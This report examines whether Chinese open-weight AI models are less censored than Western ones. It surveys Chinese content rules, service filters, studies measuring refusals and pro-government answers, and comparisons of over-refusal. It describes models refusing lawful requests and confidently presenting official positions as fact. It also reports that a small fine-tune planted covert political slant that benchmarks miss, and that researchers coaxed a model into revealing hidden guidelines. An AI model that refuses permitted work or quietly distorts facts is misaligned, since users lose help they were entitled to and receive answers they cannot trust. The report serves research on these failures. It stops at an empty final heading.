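# Political censorship in Chinese open-weight AI models and the claim that they are "less censored"

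## The "less censored" claim and China's content rules

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify. Chinese companies publish many of the most popular ones, including the start-up DeepSeek's models and the technology group Alibaba's Qwen family. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones in 2025. Some developers who build on these Chinese models say that they are less censored than Western ones because they refuse fewer ordinary requests, and that over-cautious Western companies are losing users to them. Critics reply that Chinese models follow state content rules and refuse political questions or distort the answers. Researchers including the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu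 Xu have measured this pattern.

The two sides often use "censored" to mean different things. It can mean that a model refuses contentious or risky requests of any kind, such as writing explicit fiction or explaining how a piece of malware works. Refusing a lawful, harmless request out of excessive caution is usually called over-refusal. "Censored" can also refer to political censorship, in which a model withholds or distorts political information because a government requires companies to do so. A model can do little of one and much of the other, for example by writing the fiction and explaining the malware but declining to describe what happened in Beijing in June 1989.

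Over-refusal and political censorship also need different tests. Counting refusals measures over-refusal tolerably well but misses a good part of political censorship, because a model can answer a political question by repeating the government's official position as fact (narrative endorsement), which a refusal count scores as a helpful reply. So a programmer who has never had a request declined and a critic who was given the official version of history may both be describing the same model accurately.

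### The Interim Measures and their reach

The main Chinese rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. According to the US Library of Congress's *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023), the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the measures with six other central bodies in July 2023. They took effect that August.

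Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of civic virtues. It bans incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, content that endangers national security or harms the country's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography, and false and harmful information. Some of these bans resemble those in Western companies' usage policies, but the political ones do not. The ban on harming the country's image is broad enough to cover an accurate account of a famine.

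Article 17 also requires anyone who provides a service capable of shaping public opinion or mobilising people to carry out a security assessment and complete a filing with the CAC. A general-purpose chatbot easily fits that description.

Article 2 matters most for open-weight models because it sets the scope of the Measures. They apply to services that offer generated content to the public within mainland China. They do not cover companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. If a Chinese company uploads a model's weights to Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, and a firm in Berlin runs them for German customers, neither company is offering a service to the mainland public, so on a plain reading the Measures do not apply to the model. However, the law firm Covington (2023) noted that the Measures do not define "to the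 public" and expected the phrase to be interpreted case by case.

On that reading, a company could lawfully publish an uncensored model abroad and keep a censored one at home. The likely reason not to is that the same model usually powers the company's own chatbot in China, and training a second one for foreigners costs money and may annoy officials. Political censorship in exported weights would then be a by-product of compliance at home.

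The state has other ways to control exported weights. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government can stop companies from releasing them, by legal or other means, but has so far let the releases continue. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, that would require companies to register before exporting. The trade site ChinaTechNews.com reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) that two developers had already registered. According to a state-media account summarised by the same site in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the draft covers transfers of the technology itself and exempts foreigners' use of Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. This is nearly the reverse of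 Article 2, which covers services but not the model files themselves.

### The compliance test

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, describes how a company can show that its service is acceptable. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and its introduction ties it to the filing procedure. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has published a translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard lists DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security among its drafting organisations.

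The standard lists 31 "safety risks". Eight of them come under the heading of core socialist values and follow Article 4 almost item by item. Another nine are forms of discrimination, and the rest concern commercial wrongs, personal rights and unreliable answers. Companies build their own test material around the list, to these minimum figures:

| Test material | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
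| Questions that probe for risky content | 2,000 | At least 90% of answers to a sample of 1,000 contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | At least 95% of a sample of 300 refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | At most 5% of a sample of 300 refused |
| Keyword library | 10,000 terms | None; weekly updates |

A note in the standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, with no other processing. A company therefore cannot reach the 90 percent mark by adding a filter to a model that answers freely. This matters for open-weight models because the model itself has to pass, and the effects of whatever training got it through stay in the weights people download. A model can still pass with one bad answer in ten, which is a great many for a popular chatbot, and the standard separately requires providers to screen what users type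 with keywords and classification models.

The bank of questions that a model must *not* refuse has to include at least 20 on each of China's system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". It also has to cover gender, age, occupation and health. A model that refuses every question about Chinese politics will therefore fail. It has to answer questions about China's system while avoiding all 31 risks, which pushes developers towards narrative endorsement. The 5 percent limit on refusals discourages over-refusal only on the topics in the bank, so a model that declined to explain malware could still pass.

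It is uncertain how strictly anyone applies these rules. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, and CSET doubts that the more stringent parts are enforceable, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### How the CAC enforces the rules

Most of the enforcement that outsiders can see happens before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes running totals of the services that have completed the filing, most recently in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had done so, 133 of them in the previous two months. Apps that call a model already on file go through a lighter registration with the regulator's local offices, and 955 had completed it. Every live app must display the name of its model and its filing or registration number, so an app that skipped the procedure is fairly easy to spot.

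Punishments are harder to trace. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a press report that authorities ordered two generative AI sites to stop operating in July 2023. If the date is right, the orders relied on older internet rules, because the Interim Measures were not yet in force. The authorities seem to have acted because the sites had not met the legal requirements for offering such a service, not because of a particular chatbot answer.

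### Where censorship enters

A developer can intervene before training by removing material from the data. The standard bars any source in which more than 5 percent of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes the eight core-socialist-values risks, and it requires developers to filter the rest. A companion standard covers only training data. CSET's translation of the draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, describes the rules as extending to censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule. Filtering still lets a lot through. Ablove and colleagues consider it effectively impossible to exclude everything objectionable from so much text, and a model can also produce forbidden statements that were not in its training data.

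The next stage is post-training, in which developers shape how a model answers after it has learned from bulk text. At this stage, the standard suggests using the bank of risky questions to optimise the model and then retesting it, and fine-tuning it on example answers that at least one reviewer has approved. Developers also report scores on Chinese exam collections with sections on Party ideology, though Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, points out that these benchmarks have no legal force. ChatGPT beat a Chinese model in the ideology categories of one benchmark, so a high score there measures knowledge of the official line but is weak evidence of whether a model will volunteer that line.

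Post-training gives erratic results. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times, in Chinese, why Qin Gang had lost his post as foreign minister. One answer called it a "normal cadre rotation", while the other four mentioned the reports of an extramarital affair. DeepSeek declined to say what happened during the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to the famine of 1959–61, but trained-in refusals like this appeared on average in only three runs out of five. The researchers treat these observations as anecdotal, but the inconsistency helps explain why a company with legal obligations would want something more dependable than post-training.

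A service filter is blocking software around a hosted chatbot or programming interface, and it is absent when somebody runs the model's weights elsewhere. Filters were the main subject of the study. With three experts on Chinese information controls, the team wrote 80 sensitive questions and prepared each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. In March 2025 they ran all 240 versions five times through the web versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Baidu's chatbot, ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot's Kimi. They also decrypted the traffic between the browser and the servers to compare what each company sent with what the user saw.

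They found blocking at three points:

- An input filter stops the question before the model starts on it. Four of the five services stopped "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" this way.
- At the search stage, Baidu's chatbot, DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes cut off the exchange after looking up web pages and before giving any answer.
- An output filter reads the answer as it arrives and removes it. To "Who is the leader of China?" Qwen's model correctly answered Xi Jinping, and the whole reply reached the browser, but the screen showed a content warning.

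Input blocking hardly varied between runs, but output blocking varied a great deal, presumably because the model words its answer differently each time. Overall, Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. The filters also affected users whom the Interim Measures do not cover, as the team had found the same consistent input blocking when it tried the services in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

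DeepSeek's programming interface, which developers use to connect their own software to the model, also has a filter. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed and asked DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese, to comment on each. Four requests returned the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight returned nothing. The error must come from the service, since model weights only produce text and cannot reject a request.

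The larger finding concerned the prompts that R1 did answer. R1 writes out its reasoning before it replies, and for 72 topics (about 11 percent) the reasoning contained words from the prompt while the final answer contained none. Some of those answers were plainly about something else. The measure is crude, because it would also count an answer that paraphrased the topic, but none of the 20 control topics, such as the Suez Canal blockage, produced this result. The audit cannot determine the cause. DeepSeek's technical report on R1 does not make clear whether any filter sits between the reasoning and the answer, so the omissions could come from the model's weights or from the service running it.

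Every test of a hosted service has this problem, which can make a model look more or less forthcoming than it is. If an input filter blocks the question, the model never receives it, and the downloaded version might answer in full or might also refuse. If an output filter removes the reply, the model looks less forthcoming than it is. Web search can have the opposite effect. The chatbots in the traffic study had it switched on, so a model may have repeated facts from a web page that it would not have supplied unaided.

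Excluding questions it stopped at input, DeepSeek's chatbot answered 88 percent of the time when it skipped the web search and 22 percent of the time when it completed one, with the same weights underneath. The service chose when to search, so the questions in the two groups differed, which may explain some of the gap. Testing the weights themselves requires running them outside the company's service with search turned off. Anyone with the hardware can do this with DeepSeek-V3, the model behind that chatbot, but only ByteDance can do it with Doubao, whose weights are closed.

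## The case that political censorship refutes the claim

Critics say that political censorship is enough to make a model censored, however few ordinary requests it refuses. When an over-cautious Western model refuses a request, users can see the refusal and look elsewhere, but someone who asks a Chinese model about Taiwan and gets a fluent, confident answer has no such warning. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party writes in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that DeepSeek "covertly manipulates the results it presents" to match party propaganda, "as required by Chinese law". The legal claim is doubtful for weights that run abroad, given the narrow scope of the Interim Measures. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* describes the problem as "information guidance", the party's policy of steering public opinion by shaping content rather than only deleting it.

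Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, add that censorship harms some users more than others. People who already know Chinese politics mostly ask sensitive questions to test the model, and a bad answer does them little harm. People who want background information get no answer, or a false one that they have no reason to doubt. Models can also refuse questions that don't seem political. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

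The "less censored" claim is about weights that developers download, and many of those developers work in English. Refuting it therefore requires evidence that the downloaded models censor political topics in the languages those developers use. Examples of a Chinese chatbot refusing to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese don't establish this.

### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu's study, published in PNAS Nexus in February 2026, compares nine models, four of them Chinese. Its 145 questions on Chinese politics come from Human Rights Watch reports, events that censors had removed from social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had singled out for blocking. The researchers asked nearly every model the full set in 100 separate conversations. They counted a short answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". Although crude, this rule agreed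 with human and AI raters more than 90 percent of the time.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The non-Chinese models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals.

DeepSeek's answers missed the key facts altogether about 22 percent of the time, against 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Another model's answer to a question about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall and described the government as managing the internet "in accordance with the law". These answers support the critics' case more than the refusals do, because a reader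 who has never heard of Liu cannot tell that anything is wrong. They are also harder to attribute to the state, because models often invent things about obscure people, and Pan and Xu accept that some of the errors may come from sparse training data. BaiChuan and ChatGLM missed the key facts about 8 percent of the time, roughly as often as the non-Chinese models.

Pan and Xu tested whether the Chinese models refused questions only because they had learned from an already censored Chinese internet. They asked the questions in both Chinese and English. If missing data were the whole explanation, refusals should depend mainly on the language of the question. All the models refused more in Chinese, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models.

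The gap shrank a great deal on the 30 of the 145 questions that concerned less sensitive topics, such as regulations, historical events and top leaders, on which the Chinese search engine Baidu returns information. This is good evidence that something specific to political sensitivity contributes to the gap. If the cause were that Chinese developers had less money and computing power, or built for customers who wanted different things, their models should also do badly on these milder questions.

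This does not prove that regulation caused the refusals, as Pan and Xu acknowledge. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model tested in a version from before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least, but its academic origins could also explain that. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, which is very old for this field. The researchers also used APIs to test the models, and DeepSeek's API has a service filter, so its 36 percent refusal rate cannot be treated as a property of its weights.

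### Censorship in the downloaded weights

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studied censorship that persists when people run DeepSeek-R1 themselves. On many sensitive topics, the model skipped its usual written reasoning and produced either a flat refusal or a stock passage praising China's position. For example, it answered a question about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement with a statement that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory".

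The team first looked at an existing set of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive to the party and found that one of OpenAI's models also declined around 83 percent of them. Many of the prompts were harmful requests in a Chinese setting, which most models would decline. A test built on this set would have confused ordinary safety refusals with political censorship, so the team made its own. It drew topics from an archive of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. It then removed every prompt that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept only those that R1 censored.

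That left 10,030 prompts in English. R1 answered 97.3 percent of them with a stock passage and refused only 2.7 percent, so counting refusals would have missed nearly all the censorship. The prompts are no guide to how often R1 censors political questions in general, because the team selected them for being censored. A better guide is a new set of 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, which the team did not screen in this way. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the topics, and more than 90 percent on 86. Even on the Great Leap Forward, the topic it censored least, it censored two thirds.

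Other DeepSeek models censored far fewer of the 10,030 prompts. DeepSeek-V3, which the team ran on Microsoft's cloud, answered 12.9 percent with a stock passage and refused 0.5 percent. The prompts were chosen because R1 had failed on them, so these figures don't measure how often V3 censors in general, and V3 may censor other prompts that R1 answers. Six smaller models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's output censored at most 0.3 percent.

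It takes very little training to make a model censor political topics. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so a developer who chose a model by its benchmark scores would not notice the censorship.

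Results depend on who runs the model, so a finding about one copy of R1 may not hold for another. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics, R1's answers differed from those of mostly Western models in all ten categories, while answers from the copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud did not. Hosts can add their own instructions, which may explain the difference.

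The company Interpretic AI put Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese to Qwen3.8-27B, a current open-weight model. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an AI grader judged 98 of the 113 answers on sensitive topics (87 percent) to be censored. Interpretic publishes a decensored version of the same model, so it benefits from a high figure. It did not say which model did the grading, and there was no known replication as of 1 November.

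### Official positions in place of refusals

The US government's test scores the content of answers. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body within the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to the Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the test had 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. A model's score is the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that its answers agree with. For example, an answer that endorsed one of the five talking points attached to a question would score 20 percent.

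CAISI found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models did. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 scored 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models. It also reports that CAISI ran the weights itself, so DeepSeek's service filter could not have caused the result. The difference in English is real, but "four times as many" makes it sound worse than a score of 5 percent does. CAISI is also not neutral. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the evaluation as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI" that showed why relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

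In December 2025 CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because CAISI had enlarged the question set. CAISI has published no censorship results since. Its May 2026 page on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost but not censorship, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) has no section on censorship.

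Ozerov (2026) tested newer models in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a comparison by the testing company Vals AI. Ozerov asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions and rated the answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most). DeepSeek's latest model still often refused to answer. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused, but they often endorsed the Chinese government's positions.

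Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, traced the same change within one model family, apparently Qwen, the only one in the study with three generations. Refusals fell from 25 percent to zero, while a score for pro-party slant rose to its maximum. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports a similar shift in models that also accept images. This shift is more or less what the Chinese compliance test rewards, and it makes falling refusal rates poor evidence that political censorship is going away.

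However, Chinese models vary too much to be treated as one category. When Ozerov asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and described extensive documentation by the United Nations and others. Frank screened 46 models with paired questions, such as one on Tiananmen and one on the 1970 Kent State shootings in Ohio, to see which models treated China as a special case. Only a few Chinese models did, and none of the leading Western ones. An earlier screen with eight prompts per condition had suggested a much wider problem, but the wider pattern disappeared when Frank used 32.

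Endorsement is harder to measure than refusal, because someone has to decide what counts as endorsement. Frank found that AI judges reported two to three times as much political evasion as human raters. Ozerov counts an answer as pro-China if it sides with government authority on a question of values, which a model can do without saying anything false. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, count the statement that Taiwan is part of China as a false claim, though it is as much a position in a sovereignty dispute as an assertion of fact.

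A test using a broader measure found a higher rate of biased or evasive answers. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the German AI company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and judged only 17 to 41 percent of the answers balanced. The rest repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. These figures and CAISI's single-digit English scores can both be right, because an answer can be unbalanced while agreeing with very few of the talking points on CAISI's list.

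### Other countries and other languages

CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) suggests that political censorship in some models matters even to developers whose products have nothing to do with China. In April 2026 the Bratislava-based think tank asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries, on topics from cuisine to political opposition, and dealt with Taiwan separately. Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0 (about the country in question) to 3 (barely about it, and close to official Chinese rhetoric).

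When asked in English how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then moved on to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. CEIAS gave 551 of the 5,760 English answers, just under 10 percent, a score of 2 or 3. These flagged answers clustered by topic, regardless of the country's relations with Beijing. Questions about food, geography and most of economics produced clear answers, while Kimi gave problematic answers to 69 percent of those about political opposition. Taiwan was an exception, with official Chinese framing in 81 percent of the answers, including one from Qwen about the national cuisine.

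The CEIAS results warrant caution because CEIAS asked each question once per language, used an AI grader, and reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts. CEIAS does not know whether the same models would behave this way when run locally.

Language made a large difference in this study, as it did in CAISI's. The first two rows below are CAISI's talking-point scores, from different question sets. The other four show the share of answers that CEIAS scored 2 or 3 on the ten most affected topics, which is much higher than the share across all 40 questions.

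| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5% | 12% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7% | 26% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

These gaps are wider than Pan and Xu's finding would suggest, perhaps because Pan and Xu counted refusals, mostly in much older models. Qwen's low and steady rate fits an earlier China Media Project finding about Qwen3. According to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026), researchers goaded the model into listing its guidelines for questions about China, which included being positive. CEIAS adds that the guideline the model listed for the United States, Kenya and Belgium was to be "neutral and objective". The model may have invented these guidelines, but Qwen did mostly answer CEIAS's questions about other countries that way. The exception was questions about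 each country's policy on Taiwan, where it failed 86 percent of the time in English.

Ozerov also found more pro-China answers in Chinese than in English. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports the same pattern in two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, though in Ozerov's data the difference was much larger for Chinese models. Telling a model that a US company had deployed it generally reduced the slant, and running Chinese models inside coding-agent software apparently did too. An English-speaking programmer who uses a Chinese model to write code is therefore working under the conditions where researchers have measured the least political censorship. A Chinese-speaking user in Singapore may get far more of it from the same weights.

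Most people who use these models will not have chosen them. In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported that Qwen had been downloaded more than 3 billion times and that its corporate users included Airbnb and Uber. It also cited new research in which Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. Few people ask a booking or taxi service about Hong Kong, so everyday exposure is probably less dramatic. Ozerov found that in some routine tasks, models inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan belongs to China. OpenAI's newest image model did the same. If nobody checks the output, the wording ends up in the user's document.

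## The case that the claim survives

Most defenders of Chinese open-weight models acknowledge the political censorship. They claim that the models are less likely to refuse reasonable requests, except on the talking points of the Chinese Communist Party, and that they lecture less on subjects that are controversial in the West. Somebody who wants an essay against gun control or a murder scene for a novel will probably never encounter that censorship.

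Nathan Lambert, who works on the American open-weight family OLMo, argued in Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (May 2025) that Chinese models are more permissive in general use than many American models. He accepted that they evade many requests about China but doubted that companies adopting them would care. The essay also cites research in which Chinese models matched American cultural attitudes better than American models did, regardless of the prompt's language. Lambert's judgment carries some weight because he builds rival models. However, much of his evidence came from a single project, SpeechMap, whose rankings are now less favorable to Chinese companies.

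### Refusals on subjects other than China

According to dev.ua's *Developer creates test to “assess freedom of speech” in AI chatbots*, a pseudonymous developer called xlr8harder built SpeechMap. It sends every model the same requests to write something contentious, such as satire or a case for an unpopular moral position. A second AI model labels each answer complete, evasive or a denial, and the score is the share of complete answers. An answer that argues the government's position instead of the requested one shouldn't count as complete.

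The 2025 results supported the claim's defenders. On American political speech, DeepSeek's chat model was among the most permissive, while OpenAI's newer models refused more often than its older ones. SpeechMap later began ranking companies by a six-month moving average of their models' scores, weighted towards recent releases. In the first ranking, OpenAI came 16th and Anthropic 18th out of 19 companies.

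SpeechMap's latest ranking, from 2026, is harder to summarise by nationality. The French company Mistral is first, Google third, Moonshot 12th, Alibaba 19th and Anthropic 20th. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models scored about 80 percent, against an average of 64 percent across all the answers SpeechMap has collected, so less permissive releases must have lowered the company's rank. A developer would get many more complete answers from these two models than from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 29 percent with its reasoning mode off, but fewer than from Mistral's open-weight Large 3, which scored 98 percent.

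Small differences on SpeechMap mean little. In 2026 the project replaced its AI judge, mainly to save money, and rescored its old data. The average model's score moved by only about one point, but some comparisons flipped. Google's Gemma 3 27B led Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B by nine points under the old judge and trails it by three under the new one. The new judge is a Grok model made by xAI, one of the companies in the ranking. Still, a gap of 80 to 29 is too large for the choice of judge to explain.

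The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, judged Chinese models more harshly. It ranked eight models on their "free-speech culture". DeepSeek-V3.1 came seventh with 32 percent of the available points, and Qwen3-235B came last with 22 percent. Only 16 of the 66 points depended on how the models answered prompts. The rest were for clear usage policies, openness about training, support for AI literacy and similar criteria. Qwen would have risen only to seventh if it had answered every prompt.

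The prompt results are more useful here. The team gave each model 64 lawful but controversial requests, once each and in English:

| Model | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% |
| Llama 4 | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 53% |

DeepSeek fits the defenders' account fairly well. It refused about five of the 24 requests for the arguments behind a view, all on subjects such as Tiananmen, the Uyghurs and Taiwan. No Western model refused any of them. But when the team asked for Facebook posts promoting a view, DeepSeek wrote 80 percent of them, GPT-5 68 percent and Claude 58 percent.

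Qwen fits the account badly. It refused to write 24 of the 40 Facebook posts, which also covered transgender athletes, colonial guilt and Marine Le Pen's exclusion from the French presidential election, so Chinese political sensitivities can hardly explain all the refusals. Even so, the description of Qwen as "systematically refusing to respond" in the summary of The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* is an exaggeration, since the model answered more than half the requests.

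### Western models and authoritarian governments

Defenders also argue that Western models have political blind spots. The best evidence comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). The board independently reviews Meta's content decisions and is paid for by a trust that Meta funded. In March 2026 its researchers asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively punish criticism of the authorities. The others were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US.

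The researchers wrote in English from Australia, reached the models through American cloud services and switched off the optional content filters. They also counted a flyer or poem that praised its target, or stayed neutral, as a refusal. On average the models refused 34 percent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones, with large differences between models:

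| Model | Weights | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 16% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 1% | 30% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Closed | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 4% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 0% | 30% |

The figures for permissive places, which include Taiwan, are close to a direct 2026 comparison of Chinese and Western open-weight models on the same requests. DeepSeek refused less than Claude and GPT-5.2 but slightly more than Llama. Each percentage is based on about 200 requests, so Llama refused about eight fewer than DeepSeek R1. The "less censored" claim is therefore strongest in comparison with Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models. A developer who wants downloadable weights can already choose a Western model that refuses very little.

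When asked about the restrictive places, Claude Sonnet refused far more often than either DeepSeek model. It refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, sometimes saying that it never produced such material about any political leader, but it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's ban on insulting the monarchy to a user in Australia. The Oversight Board could not establish the cause, which might be bias in the training data, caution by the companies, or both.

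The board's researchers also asked for yes-or-no opinions on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, deserved support or gave people good reasons to protest. When the subject was China, all 60 of DeepSeek V3.2's answers favoured the authorities, as did 84 percent of R1's. The figure was 3 percent for Claude Sonnet and 2 percent for Grok 4 Fast. Only 2 percent of R1's answers about Turkey favoured the authorities, so it was not deferential to governments in general.

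State influence can also reach Western models through their training data, without the state giving any company an order. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Waight and colleagues studied how state-controlled media affects language models in this way. The paper's companion site, *Model Audit*, reports an updated test of nine commercial models on 828 questions about leaders, countries and institutions in six nations. All nine, including the latest OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models tested, described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. Switching to a Western model therefore avoids only part of Beijing's influence, at least in Chinese.

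In the same test, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most pro-China model in both languages, at roughly 40 times the odds of the average model. Its English and Chinese answers differed little because the English ones were already strongly favourable, describing China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy". This weakens the assurance that people who write in English will see little of the censorship. V4 Pro also refused 22.5 percent of the questions in at least one language, about as many as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models in the test often cited a policy of non-interference when refusing questions about leaders outside China, a kind of over-refusal that the defenders' exception doesn't cover.

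Critics add that only the Chinese companies act under a government mandate. In ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, Yaqiu Wang of the University of Chicago calls the comparison with Western content rules a "false equivalence". Wang argues that American restrictions usually aim at safety and are open to public debate, at least in principle, whereas the Chinese ones come from the state and allow no appeal.

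Events since 2024 partly support this. After SpeechMap published a poor score for Grok 4 Fast, xAI rewrote the model's standing instructions, and the score rose from 78 percent to 94 percent with reasoning on and 98 percent with it off. Google's models answered 46 percent of the think tank's prompts in 2024 and 91 percent of a larger set in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 36 to 73 percent. A Chinese company that runs a public chatbot at home could not respond to complaints about Tiananmen in the same way. The mandate makes political censorship harder to correct, though that doesn't help a user whose model has just declined to criticise the Saudi crown prince.

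### How the mix of requests changes the answer

A model that often fails on one subject but rarely on others can have a lower overall failure rate than its rival, depending on what people ask. Suppose a Chinese model fails 36 percent of requests about Chinese politics and 5 percent of all others, while a Western model fails 1 percent and 8 percent, respectively. These rates are invented, although DeepSeek did refuse 36 percent of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese.

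If *p* is the share of requests that concern Chinese politics, the overall failure rates are:

- Chinese model: 0.36*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.05 + 0.31*p*
- Western model: 0.01*p* + 0.08(1 − *p*) = 0.08 − 0.07*p*

The two models fail equally often when 0.38*p* = 0.03, so *p* is about 7.9 percent. A programmer who asks about Chinese politics in one of every hundred requests would see the Chinese model fail 5.3 percent of the time and the Western one 7.9 percent. A student of modern China who asks about it in half of all requests would see them fail 20.5 and 4.5 percent of the time, respectively.

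The 36 percent has to include both refusals and answers that endorse the official position. If it counts only refusals, and the model repeats the official position in another 30 percent of its answers on Chinese politics, the model's true failure rate is 66 percent. The break-even point then falls to about 4.4 percent of requests. Counting only questions that mention China is also wrong, because CEIAS found official rhetoric in answers about other countries' politics.

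The choice of Western model matters even more. The Chinese model's advantage comes entirely from the three-point gap on ordinary requests. If the Western model fails 5 percent or fewer of those requests, as Llama and Mistral's models might, the Chinese model has no advantage at any mix of requests. The arithmetic also counts a false answer the same as a visible refusal, which the critics would dispute.

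### Permissive or poorly protected

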